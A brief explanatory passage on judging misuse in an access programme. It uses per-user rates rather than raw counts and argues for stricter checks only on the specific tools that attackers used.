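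Raw counts of misuse can mislead when the number of users changes. If a programme grows from 5,000 to 10,000 users and its misuse cases rise from 10 to 16 a month, the monthly rate has fallen from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 users. Tightening the rules for everyone would be a mistake unless the new cases were more serious.

Sometimes there are signs both that access is too loose and that it is too strict. Managers who rush to clear a long queue may approve more attackers, so misuse rises while thousands of honest people are still waiting. Tightening or loosening every check would make one of these problems worse. It would be better to find out which tools the attackers were using, put those behind a stricter check, and approve requests for the other tools faster.
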